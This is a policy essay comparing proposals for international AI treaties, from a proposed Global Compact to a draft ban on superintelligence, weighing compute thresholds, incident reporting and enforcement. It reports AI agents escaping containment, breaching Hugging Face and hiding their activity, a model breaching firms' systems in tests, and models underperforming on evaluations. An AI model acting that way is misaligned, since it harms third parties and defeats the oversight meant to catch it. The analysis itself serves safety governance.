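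Suppose testers estimate the number at 0.9 but cannot rule out any value between 0.7 and 1.1. A regulator who scales duties to probability might allow the system under strict conditions. But the system fails the group's test, because nobody can confidently show that the number is below one. This test puts the burden of proof on the developer and could be much stricter than "proportional risk governance" sounds.

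The group's own historical example does not support refusing all risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He later told the writer Pearl Buck that the project would have stopped if the chance had exceeded about three in a million, which implies that he was willing to accept a smaller risk.

According to Founding Fuel, the Compact would have five pillars:

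- an accord defining unacceptable uses of AI
- a protocol with common standards for managing frontier risks
- an exchange for incident reports, including near misses and the results of adversarial tests
- a multilateral facility to insure AI risks
- a "two-key" system, in which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer before release.

The two-key system is hard to describe as light. An overseer who can withhold approval can block a release, so the system is a form of licensing. It would also need its own trigger, because the biology model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the lowest threshold that the Compact's supporters suggest.

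The insurance facility is supposed to improve safety because insurers would demand high standards before covering a developer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives a reason to doubt this. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never built the verification methods that would have let them reduce risk as well as price it. The size of a catastrophe is another problem. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing ten trillion dollars of damage, a fair premium is one billion dollars a year. A large developer might be able to pay that, but the insurer would need ten trillion dollars in the year of the disaster.

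### Four dangers or two

The ICT4Peace Foundation's account of the launch describes the four categories of risk. The first is offensive cyber capability, including the danger that AI in nuclear early-warning systems leaves commanders too little time to think. The second is help with biological and chemical weapons, where non-experts using advanced models can already write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. The third is large-scale persuasion and manipulation. The fourth is irreversible loss of human control over systems that might copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers or improve themselves without supervision.

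The proposal's safeguards have a narrower scope. ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* describes minimum safeguards against two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that could irreversibly escape human control. But Waslekar, the group's president, wants the Compact's thresholds to apply to all four categories, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), which first appeared in Forbes.

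The difference would matter in a binding text. An AI-run cyber attack that closed a country's hospitals for a week clearly belongs among the four dangers, but few lawyers would call it a weapon of mass destruction. Manipulation is more difficult politically because governments disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and some would use a treaty duty against manipulation to silence critics abroad. Leaving it out of the binding part would reduce the risk of such abuse and make the Compact easier for governments to sign.

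### A threshold with a tenfold range

Waslekar suggests that countries treat a model as high-risk once its training compute reaches 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. GCSP's article pairs this threshold with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, and calls for reviews as algorithms improve.

The range is only a starting point for negotiation, because a rule needs a single threshold. With the chips and rental price used earlier for the EU's threshold, 10^26 FLOP costs about 110 million dollars and 10^27 about 1.1 billion. A developer that spent 300 million dollars on a training run would therefore have duties if the threshold were set at the bottom of the range, but not if it were set at the top. The illustrative model with 400 billion parameters, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below the whole range, although it is well above the EU's threshold.

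The high threshold makes the Compact's burden easy to defend, because few companies can afford such a large training run, and those that can could also pay for safety tests. The threshold's suitability is harder to defend, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability.

The capability condition could make this better or worse, depending on how drafters combine the two conditions. If either is enough, evidence of a dangerous capability would bring a smaller model into scope. If a model must meet both, as "paired with" suggests, a developer could train a very large model and have no duties until somebody demonstrated that it had a dangerous capability. In that case, the duties would also not apply to a model that hid its abilities during testing.

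### How far the major powers' rules agree

Strategic Foresight Group bases its case for the Compact on its finding that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are already adopting complementary approaches to severe risks. If so, the Compact would mostly formalize existing practice. But the instruments cited as evidence in GCSP's article vary widely in how binding they are.

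| Place | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order on government access to models before release | Voluntary for developers |
| United States | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| California and New York | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State laws |
| China | Framework from the standards committee TC260 | Guidance |
| China | Framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | A laboratory's policy |
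| United Arab Emirates | G42's framework | A company's policy |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | National law |
| European Union | AI Act | Law in 27 countries |

All eight deal with powerful models, and several use similar tools. South Korea and China have reference points near 10^26 FLOP, the American draft would set a comparable one, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of that. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) adds that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no benchmark.

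GCSP's article identifies testing before release as the strongest point of agreement among governments. The Shanghai framework calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities, and the EU can fine a developer that does no testing, while the American order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. Governments agree that somebody should test these models, but not on which tests to use, who runs them, or whether a bad result stops a release.

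Deadlines for reporting incidents vary too. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that the Compact would require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline. California normally allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

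China and the United States also rank the dangers differently. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* describes an essay that China's minister of state security published in September 2026. He ranked threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second, and did not mention extinction. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June, but his government rejects calls to slow development. That September Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", though by November he was speaking in favour of guardrails.

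Greminger argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate, and notes that states have recently agreed to a UN cybercrime convention and a treaty on ocean conservation. The United States did not sign the cybercrime convention when it opened for signature in 2025, and it signed the ocean treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it. Wagman (2026), however, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Even if two governments both thought a training run was dangerous, each might go ahead because it expected the other to.

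The main drawback of having no central regulator is that the Compact leaves open who would check that a state's tests and reports are honest. The omission does make the proposal more acceptable to Washington, which refuses to give international bodies authority over AI. Others want international bodies to have a larger role. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, favours a framework centred on the UN. In September 2026 the prime minister of Singapore and 21 other leaders backed compulsory testing before release and the sharing of incident reports. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that they also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards and enable verification.

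Governments with very different systems are converging on the measures they discuss, but much less on what developers must do. According to Founding Fuel, the group itself concludes that AI governance is becoming more multipolar and reflects regional priorities. The Compact would therefore have to create most of its binding duties. It would first need a binding legal form, because governments have used the word "compact" for non-binding agreements such as the UN's 2018 compact on migration.

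### A binding core modelled on bank rules

Stauffacher (2026) proposes a legal structure in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*. He is a former Swiss ambassador and the founder of ICT4Peace. He discloses that he prepared the text with help from Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies the rules would bind.

Stauffacher starts from the worry that "sovereign AI", many countries' wish to have their own AI, will make international rules impossible. He separates three ambitions. A country that wants its own data centres can still cooperate with others. One that wants to train its own frontier models has a reason to resist outside safety limits. One that wants to write its own rules fragments regulation most directly. He proposes binding states only where one country's AI could endanger the others.

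The binding duties would cover cases where people might lose control of a frontier system, or might use advanced AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to systems that exceed the same range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and have demonstrated the relevant capabilities. Beyond these duties, states and developers would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods, formats for incident reports and documentation. Each country would keep full discretion over everything else, including deployment, content, data and industrial policy.

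His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments left most banking rules national but agreed on common standards for "global systemically important banks", whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. These banks must hold extra capital, undergo closer supervision and have a plan for handling their own collapse.

Regulators identify systemically important banks with a score based on size, connections to other banks, how easily others could replace the bank, complexity and business across borders. The score is roughly the bank's average share of the total among the world's largest banks, with each category weighted equally. A bank with shares of 2%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 1.5% scores 1.5%, which is above the cut-off of 1.3%. Supervisors can also add a bank on their own judgment. Stauffacher wants AI rules to combine a numerical threshold with judgment in the same way.

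The comparison is useful, but it supports a binding treaty less well than he suggests. The standards for these banks are not legally binding between states. Each country puts them into its own law, and its supervisors enforce them with powers they already had to inspect banks' books. Few governments have comparable access to AI developers. The list also left out Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure American authorities judged in March 2023 to be a threat to the financial system. A model below the threshold could likewise pose a danger that regulators did not expect.

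Stauffacher's other main principle is that safety rules should depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. The same duties would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models, and he thinks this makes the rules negotiable between rivals. He is probably right, since neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a rule aimed at its own companies.

The wording of his threshold undermines this principle because it requires capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". Suppose an American company builds the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The duties apply because the model is far ahead of its predecessors. If a Chinese company builds an equally dangerous model a year later, the duties might not apply, because the American model is now the state of the art. A fixed description of the dangerous capability would treat both companies alike.

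### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to CNA, hundreds of agents took part, left notes for one another and tried to hide their activity. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that nobody noticed it until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its August technical report.

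The attack was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI contained the agents, so the Compact's ban on systems capable of irreversible loss of control would not clearly apply. The Compact's incident exchange would apply, because GCSP's article suggests a definition of a critical incident that includes autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm, deception that bypasses safety measures, and behaviour outside intended limits.

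The 72-hour deadline depends on when the clock starts. The table counts whole days.

| Clock starts | Deadline | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins, 11 July | 14 July | Deadline passes six days before it identifies its agents |
| Attack ends, 13 July | 16 July | Deadline passes four days before |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach, 16 July | 19 July | Deadline passes one day before |
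| OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | 23 July | It has three days to report |

If the reporting deadline runs from the time of an incident, a company can break the law before it knows that anything has happened. Counting from discovery instead gives a company that monitors its agents badly more time than one that monitors them well. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back to April, so a deadline counted from the incidents would have passed months before the disclosure.

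A workable rule could count the reporting deadline from when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect its own system, and separately require it to monitor agents under test. The first notice could be short, with a full account to follow. Victims should be able to report too. If Hugging Face had been able to alert an exchange that then asked every frontier developer to check its own agents, OpenAI might have recognised its agents before 20 July. The exchange would need narrow reporting categories, because "behaviour outside intended limits" could describe a chatbot that swears, and thousands of such reports would make the serious ones hard to find.

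The agents were still in testing, so duties that begin at release would have come too late. The two-key system has this weakness, and so does what the group calls demand-side governance, in which countries that import AI would set safety conditions for their own markets through procurement rules, certification or compulsory insurance. This gives influence to countries that build no frontier models, but in July they had no product to refuse.

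A duty to test before release would not have been enough, since the attack happened during a test. Developers would also need rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping the agents during testing. Stauffacher's core duties have the advantage that they can apply before release, but they require demonstrated capability. Developers run cyber evaluations partly to find out whether a model has that capability, so his condition might be met only once the dangerous event was under way.

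It is also unclear whether the models in the attack exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI withheld the training compute for GPT-4 in 2023 and has generally kept the figures for its leading models private since, so outsiders can only estimate. Developers would have to declare their training compute before a treaty could rely on the threshold.

Stauffacher's design puts common formats for incident reports in the voluntary layer. Some of this work already exists. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD head Mathias Cormann cited the Hiroshima code of conduct as an example of coordinated transparency and reporting. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) recommends starting with non-binding reporting frameworks because binding regional agreements are unlikely soon. A voluntary format makes reports easier to compare,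 but a company with an embarrassing incident can decline to use it, so the duty to report a loss of control would have to be in the binding core.

### Harms without an incident

A treaty this narrow leaves out most of what worries many experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Of the 24 risks they rated, the five they expected to cause the most severe harm in the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyber attacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Stauffacher's core deals directly with only the first and third.

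The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. If those 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so that figure is too high, but the survey gives little support to the idea that only two or four kinds of risk could lead to catastrophe.

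Some of these harms would never trigger the Compact's mechanisms. Suppose that over 15 years companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper. No system escapes and nobody files an incident report. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, so none is well beyond the state of the art. By the end, people can no longer take the decisions back because nobody remembers how to make them. This would be an irreversible loss of human control, one of the dangers the Compact is meant to prevent, but no single event would have started the 72-hour clock.

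National discretion also leaves some people harmed by AI today with less protection. Just Security reports that when Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated sexualised deepfakes, the main jurisdictions responded within days, but each followed its own timetable and law, and users in some countries could go on making the images. Stauffacher would leave content rules to each country and compares the resulting variety to federalism, where experience shows what works. This variety does little to help a victim whose images come from a country with weaker rules, and it fits poorly with a Compact whose primary objective includes human dignity.

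Supporters of a narrow core can answer that a treaty on every harm would take decades or fail. Rival states all want to protect their people from a deadly pathogen, but they disagree about free speech and who should hold power. A narrow treaty also leaves states free to address deepfakes elsewhere, as the Council of Europe's convention already does in part. This reply is persuasive for content such as deepfakes, but less so for gradual loss of control, which states would have to look for deliberately. They could do so while keeping the core narrow by regularly reviewing how far people could still run essential services without AI.

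### Access in return for restraint

Most countries have no frontier developers to restrain. The Korea Times puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%, leaving around 5% for everyone else. According to Stauffacher, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Their governments may see a treaty on extreme risk as a way for the leaders in AI to protect their position. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's call for caution seriously but similarly warns against using it as cover for entrenching American laboratories.

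Stauffacher therefore wants states to negotiate duties and access as one bargain. His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised cooperation. He also treats the treaty as a warning, because many in the global South think the nuclear powers never kept their side of the bargain, and he says access to AI would have to be "real, funded, and early".

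He proposes three routes. Countries could adapt open models to their own languages, farms and clinics, which costs far less than training a frontier model. Regions could share data centres, as European physicists share CERN. Development banks could pay for open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose makers published its parameters, data and training method. He adds that donated computers are useless without electricity, connections and engineers, so donors should finance these together.

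He also argues on security grounds that a country that rents all its computing abroad is exposed to wars in which it has no part. By his account, attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not involved in the fighting.

Providing access risks spreading the capability the treaty is supposed to contain. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the case shows how hard it is to share a technology for one purpose only. Open models are even harder to control because nobody can recall the copies.

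Most of the access Stauffacher wants lies well below the Compact's threshold. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the Compact's lower limit. Helping a health ministry adapt such a model adds very little to the danger of a pandemic.

That reply will weaken as smaller models improve, and it doesn't cover the most capable open models. Stauffacher welcomes China's release of leading models with open weights, and also wants open models to carry the same duties as closed ones. If a Chinese open model crossed the threshold and failed its safety tests, the treaty would have to either block the release and cut off a source of access, or allow it and waive the safety limit. Countries could instead use the strongest models through a supervised service, with the weights kept on the developer's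 computers. This would prevent copying but bring back the dependence that Stauffacher wants to end, so the treaty would also have to limit when a supplier could cut a country off.

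## The proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence: prohibition as the proportionate response

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft would ban the largest training runs, which the Global Compact would allow with duties attached, along with many smaller runs that developers now treat as routine.

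In their treaty text, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so they add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention use quantities of chemicals as a clue to purpose, whereas under this treaty the quantity of computation is decisive.

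### Training limits and chip clusters

The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, show officials its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, so either country could block a run in any member state. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

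The agreement would let owners of existing models keep using them, but nobody would be allowed to train those models further with more than 10^23 FLOP. A recall would be infeasible because between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

The main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the lowest figure suggested for the Compact. At the rental price used earlier, a training run at that limit costs a little over a million dollars. Apertus, the Swiss model that Stauffacher offers as an example of a public good, took about six times as much computation to train, so its makers could not legally train a successor of the same size under the agreement.

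Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, had already drafted a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above 10^21 FLOP, with yearly conferences to revise the limits as training became more efficient.

To enforce its limits, the MIRI draft controls chips. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the lower limit takes

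10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. The upper limit takes a hundred times as long, which is two years. Someone with an unmonitored set of chips could easily reach the level where monitoring starts but would need a lot of patience to reach the forbidden one.

States would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras and power meters, and could rerun a declared job to check the owner's description. They could also require slow connections between chips to limit training, which needs much more communication than running a finished model. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes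 all the machines that print their finest patterns.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, though they could admit others. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but gives every member a vote in a conference and has a council of 15. The two-country version could act faster, but it would also let two governments decide what research is legal for everyone else, which is far from the globally representative process that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want.

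### The argument that nothing less would work

The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. If so, and if nobody knows how to control such a system, requiring more careful development would not prevent those deaths. Scher and colleagues think the case for prohibition holds even on less pessimistic assumptions. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

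They support the figure with a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or otherwise belonged to the research community. If AI came to outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, so most gave a lower figure. A survey of opinion is also weak support for a probability, although nobody has a better way to measure this one.

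The second premise, that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, rests on how developers make AI. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no engineer can read a system's goals from those numbers or edit them to change the goals. Developers have not fully succeeded in stopping their models from cheating on tasks, misleading users or yielding to prompts that defeat their safeguards. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

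On this view, each of the usual alternatives leaves the central problem unsolved. Neither a licensing authority nor its applicants would know how to make superintelligence safe. CIGI's joint laboratory would have no competitors, but its scientists would lack the same knowledge. Better defences might arrive too late, because attackers can use a new biological or cyber technique before anyone has protected every target. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do the safety research, but they would have to trust those systems, or at least control them, before anyone had solved the problem.

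The reasoning is sound if both premises are true, but one is better supported than the other. The UN panel agreed that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The other premise, that a superintelligent system would probably turn against people or destroy them as a side effect, is a prediction about something nobody has built. Scher and colleagues say they give only general intuitions for why the problem looks hard and leave the full defence to other work.

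### Suitability: could a state hide a training run?

A court would probably find the draft suitable, since limits on chips and training make superintelligence harder to build. But the draft's own standard is much higher. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", so a ban that usually worked would not meet that standard.

Whether it can meet that standard depends on finding hidden chips. The table combines their judgments about detection with their estimates of training time.

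| H100-equivalents in one hidden cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About a day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years |

The middle row is the most worrying because a government that hid 1,000 chips for a year could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, thirty times the limit and close to the amount used for Llama 3 405B. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters. Their timetable is also inconsistent, since the treaty text requires states to declare every covered cluster within 120 days, while their plan for finding the chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

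Llama 3 405B is nowhere near superintelligence, so anyone who cheated on this scale with 2025 algorithms would gain little. The ban therefore starts with a large safety margin. How long it lasts depends on whether states can also stop algorithms from improving.

The draft is more vulnerable to what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and the draft relies on this when it lets owners keep running them. At the rate the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled between two and almost four times since then. If existing models can now do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive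 and might be impossible, which is why they want governments to act soon.

### Necessity: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

At the necessity step, a government defending the ban would have to show that no milder measure works as well. The obvious milder measure is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would require close oversight of models above a compute threshold and stop any that proved too dangerous.

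National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Public bodies with access to a model's inner workings would test it at intervals during development, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to pause its development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

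| | Miotti, 2023 | Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | For safety institutes to decide | 10^24 FLOP |
| Above it | Prohibition | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Prohibition, with possible exceptions |
| Research on better algorithms | No separate ban | No ban | Banned or monitored if it advances general AI |
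| Who can allow more | A new international agency | Safety institutes | The United States and China together |

The conditional treaty is the lighter burden, because a developer with a safe model could finish it. But it works as well as prohibition only if its tests reveal a danger while the model is still in training, the model does not hide what it can do, and governments order the pause before the danger becomes uncontrollable. The first condition is doubtful because Scholefield and colleagues themselves call evaluations an immature science. The second is doubtful because, as the UN panel warns, models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

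Suppose that over several years developers begin training ten models that would each cause a catastrophe if completed, and that tests have a 99% chance of catching each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the tests could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 100,000. No existing evaluation has been shown to be that reliable.

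A ban is harder to justify when failures are survivable. If a model helps criminals break into a bank, investigators can study the attack and improve the tests before the next model. A conditional treaty might then protect people about as well as a ban, in which case the ban would fail the necessity step. The case for prohibition is strongest for loss of control, because a single missed warning could leave no chance to recover and improve the tests.

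The MIRI draft still depends on evidence. Nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous system, so its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a cautious guess. Officials would test models trained with less compute to see whether the limit should be lowered, and a model that deceived them would make the limit look safer than it was. Because the draft sets its limit much further from the expected danger than the conditional treaty does, it depends on fewer correct warnings and leaves more time to respond to them.

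The conditional treaty is also unclear about what happens when a model's risk is uncertain. Scholefield and colleagues write that safety institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause when the institutes determine that it does. Many models would fall between those two findings. If development of these models may continue, the treaty permits the gamble that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. If development must pause, the treaty could stop nearly every frontier model, since Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. With a low threshold, the milder measure would then be close to a ban on training, without the limits on research.

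Governments will also need to see some warning signs before they sign either proposal. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want compulsory incident reporting early on. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist and sketch a gradual route to it that starts with declarations and shared information. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against smaller steps that let development continue, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

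### Balance: what the world would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their plan. It would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. To preserve some of AI's benefits, they would allow existing models and encourage specialised AI for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Officials could even let a medical model exceed the training limit. The ban is easier to justify if these systems can supply more of AI's benefits.

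At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected death toll would outweigh nearly nine centuries of the 900,000 lives a year in the earlier medical example. But that comparison assumes the ban removes the danger. If the world builds superintelligence anyway after 20 years, the ban's benefit is only the reduction in risk that researchers achieve in the meantime. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would be worth far more than cutting it to 9%, and nobody can say in advance how far a ban would reduce it.

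Enforcing the ban would also carry a risk. As a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to stop a project it believed was aimed at superintelligence, even in a country outside the treaty. The draft requires these "Protective Actions" to be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council would review them. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

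The legal basis for those attacks is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend the right to an attack that is about to happen, but it is much harder to extend it to a training run that might produce a dangerous machine years later. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but these show only that states sometimes act this way, and their legality is disputed. A fair assessment has to weigh the risk of war against the risk of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues estimate neither the probability nor the likely toll of such a war.

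The agreement's proponents respond to the charge that it would help authoritarian governments. They concede that tracking AI chips and researchers would give the state new powers, but argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reason to prefer the ban to an unregulated race, but a less persuasive reason to prefer it to a treaty that required public oversight of developers without restricting what scientists may study.

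### Limits on research

The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which members could not fund, host, teach or publish.

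Without these limits, the controls on chips would soon fail. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a single H100 could do the work of 16 of today's after about two and a half years, and officials would have to monitor individual chips to get the same protection. After a little over four years, a run at the unmonitored limit of 10^22 FLOP would match one at the present ceiling. Miotti would lower the thresholds in response, but before long that would mean inspecting ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues prefer restricting a fairly small group of specialists.

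Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believe that only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Under the proposed agreement, officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects and track where they work. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even so, Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies might miss a few people developing a new approach to AI on ordinary computers.

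Secrecy of this kind has precedents. Under an American law of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech. Nuclear secrecy began inside a wartime government project, whereas knowledge about AI has been public for years and millions of people have some training in it.

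Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Their guidelines left most of the field open, and regulators relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. A ban on improving general AI would prohibit the central aim of a profession, so consent would be harder to get.

Safety research is hard to separate from the work the draft prohibits. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make the systems follow human intentions. The same technique later helped turn language models into popular products. Under the draft, someone who invented a comparable method would have to ask officials whether anyone could publish it, because it might make AI both safer and more capable. Learning how a model works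 internally could also help researchers build a better one.

The draft restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. A research division would answer scientists' questions about what is restricted and could change the boundary, and officials could authorise training runs above the limit for safety evaluations. Smaller projects would still have some room, since the 10^23 FLOP allowed for retraining an older model costs about 110,000 dollars at the earlier rental price, more than many university groups can spend on one experiment.

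This answer is reasonable for safety research that uses existing models, but it is weaker on outside checking of officials' claims. Suppose officials lower the training limit because a secret new method cuts the cost of training AI to a fifth. A scientist who doubted the claim could not see the method or legally try to reproduce it. Even if the officials were honest, their agency would control the best evidence about the size of the danger on which its powers depend. The draft lets the agency's head publish detailed test results when this may be necessary to reduce the chance of extinction, but a result showing that the rules were too strict would be unlikely to meet that condition.

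An independent group of cleared scientists could review the secret evidence and publish its conclusions, including dissents. That would fall short of ordinary scientific scrutiny, but it would let someone outside the agency say that a restriction had become unnecessary. It would also help the draft meet the necessity test, which requires a state to prove its case with facts.

### How a temporary ban ends

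Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They leave the details open but suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI; an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence; strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems; and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

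In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most deal only with states that want to leave. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on computation, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. He thinks a good condition should reflect the real risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough sovereignty, and have worked in earlier treaties.

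These qualities conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that is not evidence of safety. Progress in safety research is a much better guide to the risk but much harder to measure, especially when companies stand to earn billions if officials declare the problem solved. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the testers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing restrictions, it would have relaxed them too soon.

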